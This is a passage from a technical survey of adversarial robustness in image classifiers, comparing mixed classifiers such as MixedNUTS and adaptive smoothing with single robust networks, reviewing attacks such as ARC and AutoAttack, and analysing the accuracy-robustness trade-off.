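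| Model | Images | Accuracy on all images | Accuracy on images accepted by confidence | Accuracy on images accepted by true confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Clean | 95.36% | 98.40% | 100.0% |
| Standard | PGD | 0.22% | 0.18% | 100.0% |
| Robust | Clean | 82.67% | 87.39% | 96.55% |
| Robust | PGD | 53.58% | 57.23% | 88.75% |

Accuracy on accepted images leaves out the images a classifier refuses, so it is not comparable with the clean and robust accuracies of classifiers that always answer. On the 10,000 clean test images, the robust model gets 8,267 right and 1,733 wrong. If it refuses 5% of the images it would have classified correctly, it gets about 7,854 right, and an accuracy of 87.39% on accepted images means it gets about 1,133 wrong. It makes about 600 fewer mistakes but also gives about 413 fewer correct answers, so its accuracy on all images falls from 82.67% to about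 78.5%. Raising the threshold far enough could bring accuracy on accepted images close to 100% while leaving almost every image unanswered.

Whether refusing to classify an image is better than passing it to $g$ depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be. When the images are clean, $g$ would classify many of the refused ones correctly. But if an attacker lowers $h$'s confidence, passing the image to $g$ produces a wrong answer, while refusing produces no answer.

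The second row of the table shows why the standard model's own confidence cannot serve as the selector. Under attack, the standard model $g$ classifies 22 of 10,000 images correctly, and its accuracy is even lower on the images where it is confident. A rule that selects $g$ whenever it is confident would therefore send it exactly the images on which the attack has succeeded. No confidence threshold helps, because $g$ is as confident in its wrong answers under attack as it is in its right answers on clean images.

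An attacker can also manipulate a network's confidence without changing its predictions. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) presents an attack whose minuscule perturbations make a network more confident in its wrong predictions than in its right ones. The attack works on ordinary softmax confidence, deep ensembles (which average several networks), and SelectiveNet (an architecture that learns when to abstain). The test networks included MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0, which are standard designs, so the result does not show that the confidence of an adversarially trained $h$ is as easy to manipulate. However, testing $h$ only against attacks that try to change its predicted class gives little evidence of whether a selector based on its confidence is robust.

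Pang and colleagues try to get closer to true confidence by training a small extra network $A(x)$, with outputs between 0 and 1, alongside the classifier. They define the rectified confidence as $R(x)=c(x)A(x)$, where $c(x)$ is the classifier's confidence. The ideal output $A^*(x)$ is the probability of the correct class divided by the probability of the predicted class. It equals 1 when the prediction is right. When the prediction is wrong, it is at most $(1-c(x))/c(x)$, because the correct class has probability at most $1-c(x)$.

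Suppose that $A$ is within $\xi/2$ of this ideal, for some $\xi$ between 0 and 1, and that the system first refuses every image with a confidence of $\frac{1}{2-\xi}$ or less. For a correct prediction,

$$R \;\ge\; c\Big(1-\frac{\xi}{2}\Big) \;>\; \frac{1}{2-\xi}\cdot\frac{2-\xi}{2} = \frac12,$$

and for a wrong one,

$$R \;\le\; c\Big(\frac{1-c}{c}+\frac{\xi}{2}\Big) = 1-c\Big(1-\frac{\xi}{2}\Big) \;<\; \frac12.$$

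A second threshold at one half then separates right from wrong answers without error. For example, with $\xi=0.5$, $A$ may be off by 0.25, and the first threshold is about 0.67.

The mathematics is sound, but the assumption about $A$ is hard to satisfy. The bound has to hold at the attacked image, and an attacker can search for images where it fails. Pang and colleagues suggest that learning $A$ to this accuracy could be easier than learning a robust classifier. If the bound held throughout the attack budget and the first threshold rejected few clean images, the result would be a strong detector. Tramèr's reduction would then turn that detector into a classifier that, at half the budget, is far more robust than any trained so far.

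Pang and colleagues also designed adaptive attacks against the extra network. They report that the network improved accuracy on the inputs the system answered, across several methods of adversarial training and with little extra computation. They train $A$ and the classifier together, using shared layers, so a user can't simply add $A$ to a finished $h$ as they could a confidence threshold.

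## Do the gains survive stronger and independent attacks?

The designers of each method reported nearly all the robust accuracies given so far, and they also chose the attacks. The gains in clean accuracy are not in doubt, because anyone can check them by running the models on unaltered images. But robust accuracy is an upper estimate that a better attack can only lower. If it fell far enough, the methods would have lost much more robustness in exchange for clean accuracy than their designers reported.

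### Who has attacked what

Designers know their own defence best, but they have little reason to look for a stronger attack once one has failed. A standard benchmark runs the same attacks on every defence, which makes the results comparable, but those attacks aren't tailored to the weak points of a particular design. The most convincing evidence of robustness is a failed attack by outsiders who studied the defence and wanted to break it.

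Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) chose AutoAttack as the standard test for the *RobustBench* leaderboard. They also welcome adaptive attacks from outside, especially where AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate of robustness, to keep new defences from adapting too closely to AutoAttack. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) covers attacks and images unlike those in training. The table shows which tests each method has had.

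| Method | Attacks by its designers | Standard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-weight mixture | PGD on each model and on the whole | – |
| Adaptive smoothing | PGD, AutoAttack and an adaptive version | RobustBench, OODRobustBench |
| MixedNUTS | Adaptive AutoAttack with a differentiable stand-in | RobustBench |
| Two-token soup | PGD; AutoAttack on the robust mode | – |
| Jointly trained mixture | PGD and AutoAttack, on the whole and on its parts | – |
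| Early exits | 20-step PGD on single exits and on all of them | – |
| TORA-ViT | FGSM and 5-step PGD at a small budget | – |

The certified selectors, ACE and ACES, are a separate case because a valid proof rules out any successful attack within the certified radius. No independent group appears to have published an attack designed to break any of the methods in the table.

Soon after MixedNUTS came out in 2024, RobustBench ranked it third on CIFAR-10 and adaptive smoothing fourth. RobustBench flags neither result as potentially unreliable. It lists two robust accuracies for MixedNUTS, and the lower one comes from an attack by the method's own designers.

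Croce and colleagues' worry about defences that adapt to AutoAttack applies directly to adaptive smoothing, because its mixing network was trained on two of AutoAttack's four components. A different kind of attack would therefore be a more informative test than another run of AutoAttack.

### A randomised ensemble whose gain vanished

In 2020, Pinot and colleagues proposed a defence that picks one of several networks at random each time it classifies an image. It seemed about 15 points more robust than a single adversarially trained network. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that this gain was an artefact of the attack used to measure it.

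The ensemble resembles a mixed classifier in one important respect. Its first member, $f_1$, is an ordinary adversarially trained network, which answers about 90% of the time. The second, $f_2$, trains only on images altered to fool the first. If member $f_i$ answers with probability $\alpha_i$, the expected accuracy on an altered image is

$$L(\delta)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,\mathbb{1}\{f_i(x+\delta)=y\}.$$

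This quantity changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Pinot and colleagues therefore ran PGD on the average loss, $\sum_i\alpha_i\,\ell(f_i(x+\delta),y)$. This adaptive attack accounts exactly for the random choice of member, but the direction that raises the average loss fastest can be a compromise that fools no member.

For example, suppose two linear classifiers each answer half the time. Both classify an image correctly, and the image lies 0.8 from each of their decision boundaries, in perpendicular directions. The attacker may move it a Euclidean distance of 1. Moving straight towards one boundary fools that classifier and lowers the expected accuracy to 50%, which is the worst case. But an attack that follows the gradient of the average loss moves diagonally between the two, and a diagonal step of length 1 covers only 0.71 towards each boundary. Both classifiers stay correct,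 so the measured accuracy is 100%.

Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that this is a general flaw. For linear classifiers with weight vectors $w_i$ and a label $y$ of $1$ or $-1$, the gradient of the average loss is

$$-y\sum_i \alpha_i\lambda_i w_i, \qquad 0<\lambda_i<1.$$

This is also the direction PGD would take against a single linear classifier with weights $\sum_i\alpha_i\lambda_i w_i$, so the attack targets an auxiliary classifier that need not be in the ensemble. If the members' gradients point in opposite directions, the terms can cancel and the attack stops moving. Training members to have dissimilar gradients, a common way to build ensembles, can therefore raise measured robustness without making the ensemble more robust.

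Their own attack, ARC, deals with the members one at a time:

1. Start with the member that answers most often.
2. Approximate that member by a linear function near the current image, and find the nearest boundary with another class and the direction $v$ that leads to it.
3. Replace the current perturbation $\delta$ with $\gamma(\delta+\beta v)$. The constant $\beta$ makes the step long enough to cross the boundary if it is within reach, and $\gamma$ scales the result to the permitted size.
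4. Keep the new perturbation only if the expected accuracy of the whole ensemble does not rise.
5. Go on to the next member, and repeat the whole cycle many times with small steps.

Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that, for an ensemble of two-class linear classifiers that all classify the original input correctly, ARC finds a perturbation that lowers the accuracy whenever one exists. There is no such proof for deep networks, but the results in the table are clear. It lists the robust accuracy of two-member ensembles, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet.

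| Dataset and network | Single network, PGD | Ensemble, PGD on average loss | Ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

Under ARC, every ensemble is less robust than the single network inside it. Judging by the size of the loss, the second member contributed almost nothing under attack. If an attacker could always fool the second member, an ensemble that uses the first 90% of the time would keep 90% of the first member's robust accuracy. For the ResNet-20 pair on CIFAR-10 that is 41.1%, and the measured figure under ARC was 40.71%. For the ResNet-18 pair it is 46.6%, and the measured figure was 47.43%.

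The comparison in the table is slightly unfair to the ensembles because the single networks faced only PGD. Dbouk and Shanbhag also ran a comparison that used ARC throughout while varying how often the first member answered. The ensemble was always most robust when the first member answered every time, and unequal attacks can't explain this result.

More computation did not help the old attack. When PGD on the average loss used ten random restarts, the ResNet-20 ensemble's robust accuracy was 62.95%, compared with 61.10% without restarts. The restarts found perturbations that had a larger average loss but caused fewer errors. An evaluator who saw robust accuracy settle as the attack ran longer could easily have concluded that the defence was sound.

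Low transfer of attacks between members was just as misleading. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three networks trained with DVERGE, a method designed to give networks different weaknesses. Each withstood about 87% of the perturbations made for the others, but none of those made for itself. Choosing among the three at random gave 43.36% accuracy under the old attack and 14.88% under ARC. The standard and robust halves of a mixed classifier also have different weaknesses, but this result shows that such a difference is, on its own, little evidence of robustness.

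### Fooling both halves of a mixture

The flaw in the attack on randomised ensembles does not directly apply to mixed classifiers. A mixture averages the two models' probabilities and then makes one deterministic prediction, so an attacker can follow the gradient of the mixture's output. The claims for mixed classifiers are also more modest, since Bai and colleagues report slightly less robustness than $h$ has, whereas Pinot and colleagues reported more than their robust member had.

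A related problem remains, because the gradient can concentrate on one model and neglect the other. With two classes, let $d_g$ and $d_h$ be the leads of the right class over the wrong one in the logits of $g$ and $h$. The gradient of the mixture's probability for the right class is then

$$(1-\alpha)\,G_y(1-G_y)\,\nabla d_g + \alpha\,H_y(1-H_y)\,\nabla d_h.$$

Suppose $\alpha=0.7$, and on a clean image $g$ assigns the right class a probability of 0.999 and $h$ assigns it 0.8. The gradient of the mixture then multiplies $\nabla d_g$ by about 0.0003 and $\nabla d_h$ by 0.112. Unless $g$'s logits are several hundred times more sensitive to the image than $h$'s, the attack's first steps follow $h$'s gradient almost entirely.

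This is a poor strategy for the attacker. As long as $g$ stays correct and certain, the mixture fails only if $h$'s margin for the wrong class exceeds 0.43. If the attacker fools $g$ first, which is easy, the mixture fails once $h$'s margin for the right class drops below 0.43. An attack that never targets $g$ would therefore overstate the mixture's robustness.

In the fixed-weight experiments on CIFAR-10, PGD did not generally get stuck in this way. On the images it produced, $g$ was less accurate than $h$ at nearly every mixing weight, so the attack was working against $g$. The results for the more elaborate systems are less reassuring. For the jointly trained mixture of experts, attacking only the standard half did more damage than attacking the whole, as one would expect if the full attack focused on the other half or could not get useful gradients from the standard one.

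MORA, an attack on ensembles that Yu, Gao and Xu published in 2022, adjusts the weight of each member's gradient during the attack so that no single member dominates. A similar attack on a mixed classifier would increase the weight of $g$'s gradient until $g$ predicts a suitable wrong class, then shift weight to $h$ while keeping $g$'s prediction wrong. The attack also has to push both models towards the same wrong class. If $g$ predicts "dog" while $h$ is moving towards "fox", neither class may gain enough to overtake the right one.

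Similar imbalances occur inside single networks. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) presents an attack that splits the usual objective, the gap between the scores of the right class and a wrong one, into its two terms and explores each separately. It lowered the measured robustness of six defences by more than 2 points relative to the best earlier attack. For one defence, Sense, measured robustness was more than 10 points lower than under an attack using AutoAttack's logit-ratio loss.

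Designers' own adaptive attacks often miss such problems. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences from leading conferences in 2020, although most of the original papers had included an adaptive attack. The broken defences included ensembles trained for diversity. Tramèr and colleagues built a new attack for each defence, since an attack that broke one might not suit the next.

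For a mixed classifier, this would mean starting from the rule that decides between $g$ and $h$, such as the threshold rule in MixedNUTS. An additional test that takes little compute is to run the mixture on images altered to fool $g$ alone or $h$ alone and count an image as lost if any version of it fools the mixture, which can only tighten the upper bound on robust accuracy.

### What AutoAttack's warning can miss

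Bai and colleagues report that the flagged CIFAR-10 defence, SODEF, which uses a neural differential equation, fell from 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack to 64.20% under an adaptive attack. The warning was justified for SODEF, but the published mixtures have not triggered it.

However, the lack of a warning is weak evidence. With a threshold of 0.2 points, a warning appears only if Square Attack finds 20 more vulnerable images among the 10,000 in the CIFAR-100 test set. When MixedNUTS was attacked through its nonlinear transformation, Square Attack found only 12, although masking was hiding another 117. Masking that hid more than the method's entire reported loss of robustness would therefore not have triggered a warning.

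Square Attack misses so much because it searches at random with a limited number of queries. It can expose severe gradient masking, where gradients are useless and random search works better, but it is too weak to reveal moderate masking in a fairly robust system.

### An independent test on unseen attacks and shifted images

The most extensive independent test of a mixed classifier is in OODRobustBench, for which Li and colleagues evaluated 706 robust models. They tested both the CIFAR-10 version of adaptive smoothing and, on its own, the robust network from Wang and colleagues that it uses as $h$, so comparing the two results shows what mixing changed.

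They used two kinds of shift. In the first, the images change. Li and colleagues used four other collections of images with the same classes as CIFAR-10, along with 15 corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, each at five levels of severity. They then attacked the models on these images with the usual budget of 8/255. In the second, the images are ordinary CIFAR-10 test images but the attack is one the models did not see in training. There were six of these:

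- a larger budget of 12/255 in the maximum norm;
- a Euclidean budget of 0.5;
- PPGD and LPA, which limit how different the image looks according to a neural network;
- ReColor, which changes colours;
- StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly.

| Measure | $h$ alone | Adaptive smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, ordinary images | 93.2% | 95.2% |
| Clean accuracy, shifted images | 76.0% | 79.0% |
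| Under the usual attack, ordinary images | 70.7% | 69.5% |
| Under the usual attack, shifted images | 44.4% | 43.3% |
| Average under six unseen attacks | 35.8% | 46.7% |

The first four rows support the method. Mixing raises clean accuracy by 3.0 points on shifted images and 2.0 points on ordinary ones. It lowers robustness by about one point on both, so it has not made the system unusually fragile when the images change.

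The reported figures probably overstate the mixture's robustness slightly. Evaluating each model 80 times with AutoAttack would have taken too long, so Li and colleagues used MM5, which is about 32 times faster and, they found, gives similar results. For $h$ alone, accuracy is 70.7% under MM5 and 70.69% under AutoAttack. For the mixture, it is 69.5% under MM5 and 68.06% under AutoAttack. MM5 therefore misses about 1.4 points of vulnerability in the mixture but almost none in $h$, so the true loss from mixing is at least 2.6 points. On the other hand, MM5 was absent from the mixing network's training and still did less damage than AutoAttack, which is mild evidence against the worry that the network learned only to resist AutoAttack.

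The last row is the surprising one. Adaptive smoothing is 10.9 points more robust to unseen attacks than its own robust half, which put it first in the combined ranking. Li and colleagues also compare each model with a linear trend. They fit a line $\beta(\cdot)$ that predicts robustness under shift from ordinary robustness, and define

$$R'(f) = R_{\text{ood}}(f) - \beta\big(R_{\text{id}}(f)\big),$$

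where $R_{\text{id}}$ is ordinary robustness and $R_{\text{ood}}$ is robustness under shift. Under unseen attacks, adaptive smoothing is 9.41 points above the trend, and Li and colleagues name it among a few promising methods. Bai and colleagues cite the result as verification that their mixture is both more accurate and more robust to unfamiliar attacks.

There is good reason to doubt that the gain is real. In this mixture, $g$ has at most 4% of the weight. By the same arithmetic as in the margin lemma, the mixture is wrong whenever an attacker makes $h$ score a wrong class above the right one by more than $0.04/0.96\approx0.042$, whatever $g$ predicts. The mixture can therefore be more robust than $h$ only on images where the attacker can make $h$ misclassify, but never by more than that margin. This system also rescales $h$ to be less confident, which brings somewhat more images within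 the margin. It would still be surprising for so many to fall there, particularly under attacks that $h$ was not trained against.

An average gain of 10.9 points over six attacks is 65 points in total, so if mixing brought no gain under the two norm-bounded attacks, it would have to add an average of over 16 points under the other four. A simpler explanation is that these attacks work less well against a system with two classifiers and a mixing network than against the single networks they were designed for. None of the attacks targeted the mixing network or the way it combines the models.

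MMA, a form of adversarial training that is also on the list of promising methods, is 10.74 points above the trend, but it is one of the six defences whose robustness *Imbalanced Gradients* found to be overestimated by more than 2 points. This also suggests that a high score on unseen attacks may partly reflect how hard a model is to attack with standard tools. One could test this for adaptive smoothing by making images that fool $h$ by a wide margin under each of the six attacks, then running them through the mixture.

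### Attacks stronger than AutoAttack

Several attacks published since 2024 give lower robustness figures than AutoAttack. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) introduces one called PMA. Combining it with the version of Auto-PGD that aims at several wrong classes lowered measured robustness by up to 0.52 points. Adding more attacks, up to an ensemble of 17, lowered it further, but the largest difference from AutoAttack among leading CIFAR-10 defences was 0.99 points, for a model ranked third.

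Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, drop the fixed budget. Their attacks look for the smallest perturbation that changes each prediction, which gives robust accuracy at every budget from one run. To judge an attack $a$, they compare it with the best result that any attack in their pool found for each image. Let $A_a$ be the area under the curve of robust accuracy against budget, $A_{*}$ the area under the curve for the best results combined, $\rho(0)$ clean accuracy, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ the budget at which the best attacks leave nothing correct. The attack's score is

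$$\frac{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_{\min}-A_a}{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_{\min}-A_{*}},$$

which equals 1 when it matches the best result at every budget.

The combinations of attacks were chosen using 17 models and tested on 13 others. In the maximum norm, the largest combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13. The margins were small because AutoAttack already scored between 98.3% and 99.7% on all of them. In the Euclidean norm, the combination beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13. None of the 30 models in the study is a mixed classifier.

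For single adversarially trained networks, then, general-purpose attacks find little that AutoAttack misses. This may not hold for mixtures. The score is relative to a pool of attacks, so it would not reveal a weakness that all of them miss. The attacks in this pool also rely on the model's gradients, so if they were run unchanged on MixedNUTS, they would encounter the same flat vote and clamped logits as AutoAttack. They would need a differentiable stand-in to give an informative result.

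Even a slightly stronger attack matters when the claimed loss in robust accuracy is small. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS loses 0.87 points relative to the robust classifier $h$. An attack that removed one further point from the mixture and nothing from $h$ would more than double that loss. Removing a point from both would leave the comparison unchanged, so a new attack has to be run on $h$ as well.

Measuring accuracy at every budget would also show where mixing helps and where it hurts. On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS is 1.92 points more accurate than $h$ at a budget of zero and 1.36 points less accurate at 8/255. On these measurements, the two accuracy curves must cross between those budgets, so the mixture may also be more accurate on images attacked with smaller budgets. Above 8/255 the gap could widen, because the mixture's threshold was chosen to protect $h$'s margins at that one budget. Scionis and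 colleagues argue for publishing whole curves because rankings change with the budget. When they changed the maximum-norm budget from its usual value, all ten of their ImageNet models moved at least two places in the ranking.

### Mixtures against the best single networks

Single networks have improved since Bai and colleagues built their mixtures. The most robust one RobustBench lists for CIFAR-10 is a WideResNet-94-16 from Bartoldson and colleagues (2024).

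| CIFAR-10 system | Clean accuracy | Lowest reported robust accuracy, 8/255 | Clean mistakes per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust half of MixedNUTS | 93.27% | 71.07% | 673 |
| MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% | 481 |
| Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% | 477 |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 632 |

The newer network misclassifies 151 more clean images than MixedNUTS but correctly classifies 400 more images under attack. It probably also needs less computation. A WideResNet-70-16 takes 77.6 billion operations per image, and scaling that figure by depth gives about 106 billion for the newer network, compared with 151 billion for MixedNUTS. These figures exclude training, which a user of finished models does not have to do.

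Which system is better depends on how often attacks occur. If the mixture gains $a$ points on clean images and loses $b$ points on attacked ones, it makes fewer mistakes overall as long as the share of attacked images is below

$$\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

If all mistakes are equally serious and every attack uses the full budget, MixedNUTS is a better choice on CIFAR-10 than its own robust classifier until 59% of images are attacked. It is a better choice than the newer network only until 27% are attacked. Most services would still be well below 27%, but better single networks have roughly halved the range of attack rates in which this mixture is worth using.

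The same formula indicates how much an outside attack could change. Suppose an attack lowered the robust accuracy of MixedNUTS by a further 7.08 points, as happened to SODEF, without affecting $h$. On CIFAR-10, the limit against its own robust half would fall from 59% to 19%. On CIFAR-100, where mixing adds 7.86 points of clean accuracy, it would fall from 90% to 50%. The case for mixing on CIFAR-100 could therefore hold even if a new attack proved much stronger, but on CIFAR-10 it depends much more on the designers' attacks having been close to the strongest possible.

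## What the gains say about the accuracy–robustness trade-off

If the published robust accuracies are about right, mixing recovers much of the clean accuracy that the robust classifier $h$ lacks and loses little robustness. This suggests that $h$ did not have to lose all of that accuracy to be robust. How strongly the results support this depends on which images the mixtures correct and how an attacker can exploit the corrections.

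### Which images the mixtures correct

On CIFAR-100, $h$ classifies 42.67% of the test images correctly even under AutoAttack. It classifies another 32.55% correctly only when they are not attacked, and misclassifies the remaining 24.78% even without an attack. The table shows the same breakdown for the standard classifier $g$ and for the two mixtures that Bai and colleagues built from $g$ and $h$.

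| System | Right under AutoAttack | Right only until attacked | Wrong without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g$ alone | 0.00% | 91.38% | 8.62% |
| $h$ alone | 42.67% | 32.55% | 24.78% |
| MixedNUTS | 41.80% | 41.28% | 16.92% |
| Adaptive smoothing | 38.72% | 46.49% | 14.79% |

Correcting $h$'s mistake on a clean image does not in itself lower robustness, because the image already counts as a failure in $h$'s robust accuracy. But the corrected predictions remain easy to attack because they come from $g$. About half of MixedNUTS's correct predictions on clean images fail under attack, compared with 43% of $h$'s.

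The mixture loses robust accuracy because it cannot distinguish images that $h$ classifies correctly under any permitted perturbation from images that $h$ misclassifies even when clean. It follows $g$ whenever $h$'s confidence is low. An attacker can therefore perturb an image of the first kind until $h$'s confidence is as low as it is on its clean mistakes. The mixture then follows $g$, whose prediction the attacker has also made wrong.

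### Gain and loss as probabilities

For MixedNUTS, both effects depend on one number, the threshold $t=(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. Let $k$ be the class that $g$ predicts for an image $x$, and let $D(x)=\max_i H_i(x)-H_k(x)$ be the amount by which $h$ prefers its own top class to $k$. The mixture follows $g$ when $D(x)\le t$, so its gain in clean accuracy over $h$ is

$$\Pr[\,h \text{ wrong},\ g \text{ right},\ D\le t\,]\;-\;\Pr[\,h \text{ right},\ g \text{ wrong},\ D\le t\,].$$

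The loss of robustness depends on the worst point that an attacker can reach. For an image with correct class $y$, let

$$\underline{m}(x)=\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\Big(H_y(x+\delta)-\max_{i\ne y}H_i(x+\delta)\Big).$$

The robust accuracy of $h$ is the probability that $\underline{m}(x)$ is positive. By the margin lemma, the mixture stays correct wherever $\underline{m}(x)$ is at least $t$. The robust loss is therefore at most

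$$\Pr[\,0<\underline{m}(x)<t\,].$$

This is an upper bound because the attacker must find a point where the margin is low and $g$ also predicts the specific wrong class the attack needs.

Raising $t$ lets the standard classifier $g$ correct more of the robust classifier $h$'s mistakes, but it also lets an attack on $g$ overturn more of the answers $h$ gets right. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS lost 0.87 percentage points of robust accuracy in exchange for a mix in which about half of $h$'s mistakes on clean images could be corrected.

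The bound can also guide the choice of robust model. Bai and colleagues advise comparing candidates by the share of images on which each is robust with a certain margin. Suppose one model is robust on 43% of images, but an attacker can push the margin below $t$ on a tenth of those. Another is robust on only 42%, but an attacker can push the margin below $t$ on just one in fifty of those. The bound guarantees a mixture 38.7% robust accuracy with the first model and 41.2% with the second, so the model with lower robust accuracy may be the better one to use in the mixture.

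### Comparison with a coin flip

Anyone who has two models can get an intermediate balance by choosing between them at random. If the coin picks $g$ with probability $q$, expected clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 is $75.22+16.16\,q$. Matching the 83.08% of MixedNUTS takes $q=0.486$. Since AutoAttack fools $g$ on every image, only the answers from $h$ survive, and robust accuracy is

$$(1-0.486)\times 42.67\% \approx 21.9\%.$$

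(The coin flip would keep slightly more if fooling each model took a different perturbation on some images.) MixedNUTS keeps 41.80%, nearly 20 points more than the coin flip. A coin flip ignores the image, so this difference measures how much the mixture gains from $h$'s confidence.

The next table makes the same comparison on other datasets. The clean gap is the difference in clean accuracy between $g$ and $h$.

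| Mixture | Share of clean gap closed | Robust points lost | Robust accuracy | Coin flip with equal clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS | 49% | 0.87 | 41.80% | 21.9% |
| CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing | 62% | 3.95 | 38.72% | 16.3% |
| CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS | 37% | 1.36 | 69.71% | 45.0% |
| ImageNet, MixedNUTS | 35% | 1.06 | 58.50% | 38.6% |

On CIFAR-100, the coin flip loses 2.64 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy gained. MixedNUTS loses 0.11 and adaptive smoothing 0.40. Going from MixedNUTS to adaptive smoothing adds 2.13 clean points and loses 3.08 robust ones, or 1.45 robust points per clean point, which is much higher than either method's overall ratio. The two methods differ in several ways, so this only hints that further corrections sacrifice more robustness once the mixture has corrected the mistakes about which $h$ was least confident.

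### A perfect weight, given the label

In the adaptive smoothing paper, Bai and colleagues prove that some weighting function $\alpha(x)$ would combine the full clean accuracy of $g$ with the full robustness of $h$. Their main assumption is that no point lies within the budget $\epsilon$ of two images with different labels. There is then a function $\alpha$ for which

$$\Pr[\text{mixture right at } x+\delta]\;\ge\;\max\big\{\Pr[g \text{ right at } x+\delta],\ \Pr[h \text{ right at } x+\delta]\big\},$$

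whatever distribution the perturbations $\delta$ come from, provided they stay within the budget. With $\delta=0$, the mixture is at least as accurate as $g$ on clean images. With worst-case perturbations, it is at least as robust as $h$.

By assumption, every point an attacker can reach belongs to only one label. At each such point, set $\alpha=0$ if $g$ predicts that label and $\alpha=1$ otherwise. The mixture is then right whenever at least one of the two models is right.

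This $\alpha$ depends on the correct label, which a real system doesn't have. Anyone who knew the label at every such point could ignore both models and return the label, which would give 100% clean and robust accuracy. The assumption alone therefore implies that a perfect classifier exists, and the theorem adds little to that. It shows that a mixture can have both accuracies in principle, but not that anyone can learn the required $\alpha$. With two classes, learning $\alpha$ is no easier than learning to classify the images on which the models disagree, because exactly one model is right on each image and choosing a model means choosing a class.

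Bai and colleagues acknowledge that such a function can be hard to find. They note that a mixing network has an easier task because its output doesn't have to jump between 0 and 1. Intermediate values of $\alpha$ also improve the balance between accuracy and robustness.

A function that uses less information would also be enough. It sets $\alpha=1$ at every point within $\epsilon$ of an image that $h$ classifies robustly, and $\alpha=0$ everywhere else. The mixture then keeps all of $h$'s robust answers and correctly classifies every clean image that $g$ gets right. To learn this function, a network would have to distinguish attacked versions of images that $h$ handles well from clean images that $h$ gets wrong, including images it has never seen. The confidence of $h$ partly separates these two groups, which is why MixedNUTS can close half the gap with so little computation.

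### How much of the loss comes from training

On an optimistic reading, $h$ lost some of its accuracy because of how people train robust networks, and a classifier can do better. If the robustness figure of 41.80% holds, a system can be that robust and still have 83.08% clean accuracy. This level of robustness then requires giving up at most 8.30 points of clean accuracy relative to $g$, about half of the 16.16-point gap between $g$ and $h$. However, the mixture does not beat $h$ outright, because $h$ is 0.87 points more robust.

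Experiments on single networks also suggest that adversarial training loses some clean accuracy unnecessarily. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) compares two versions of ReBAT, a form of adversarial training, on CIFAR-10. Using a stronger attacker late in training, with a budget such as 10/255, raised accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.2 points, from 50.72% to 50.91%, but lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points, from 82.09% to 77.57%. The paper's own method, RPAT++, was slightly better than ReBAT on both measures, with 82.63% clean accuracy and 51.00% under AutoAttack.

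Many researchers assume that better training can reduce the loss of clean accuracy. Bai and colleagues list Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) among those who try to reconcile robustness with accuracy, mostly by improving robust training. According to *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026), additional unlabelled data can also improve the achievable combinations of clean and robust accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (2026) cites theoretical work that casts doubt on whether robustness has to reduce accuracy at all, and aims to raise both.

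Some of $h$'s mistakes on CIFAR-100 may also occur because it was trained on fewer real photographs than $g$. But extra photographs cannot explain the whole advantage of mixing, because on CIFAR-10 a mixture of two TRADES networks also beat single TRADES networks trained for intermediate balances of accuracy and robustness.

### Limits that also apply to mixtures

On a less optimistic reading, mixing two models cannot get around any limit that the data impose on every classifier, because a mixture is itself a classifier. Tsipras and colleagues (2019) showed, in the words of *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, that robustness and accuracy can conflict inherently "under certain data distributions". *VanillaBench* (2026) omits that qualification and presents the result as proof that the trade-off is inherent, but a limit for one distribution need not hold for photographs.

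*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a distribution of this kind, with one robust feature and many fragile ones. Suppose the class is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The robust feature gives the correct class for 90% of inputs, and the attacker cannot change its sign. Each of the 900 fragile features is a random number with a mean of 0.1 times the class and a standard deviation of 1. A single fragile feature barely predicts the class, but the sum of all 900 has the correct sign for $\Phi(0.1\sqrt{900})=\Phi(3)\approx99.87\%$ of inputs. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.2 can shift every mean to $-0.1$ times the class, and the sum then has the wrong sign for about 99.87% of inputs.

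The robust feature gives the wrong class for 10% of clean inputs, and only the fragile features can correct those mistakes. But after an attack, an input whose robust feature is correct looks exactly like a clean input whose robust feature is wrong: in both, the fragile features point the other way. Inputs with a correct robust feature are nine times as common. A classifier that trusts the fragile features here gains one point of clean accuracy for every nine points of robust accuracy it loses. In general, if the robust feature is correct with probability $p\ge\frac12$, every classifier satisfies

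$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\times\text{clean error}.$$

With $p=0.9$, a classifier with 95% clean accuracy can have at most 45% robust accuracy. Suppose $h$ uses only the robust feature, which gives it 90% clean and robust accuracy, and $g$ uses only the sum of the fragile features. Choosing randomly between $g$ and $h$, with probabilities set to give 95% clean accuracy, gives about 44.5% robust accuracy. At that clean accuracy, no mixing network or transformation could improve robust accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

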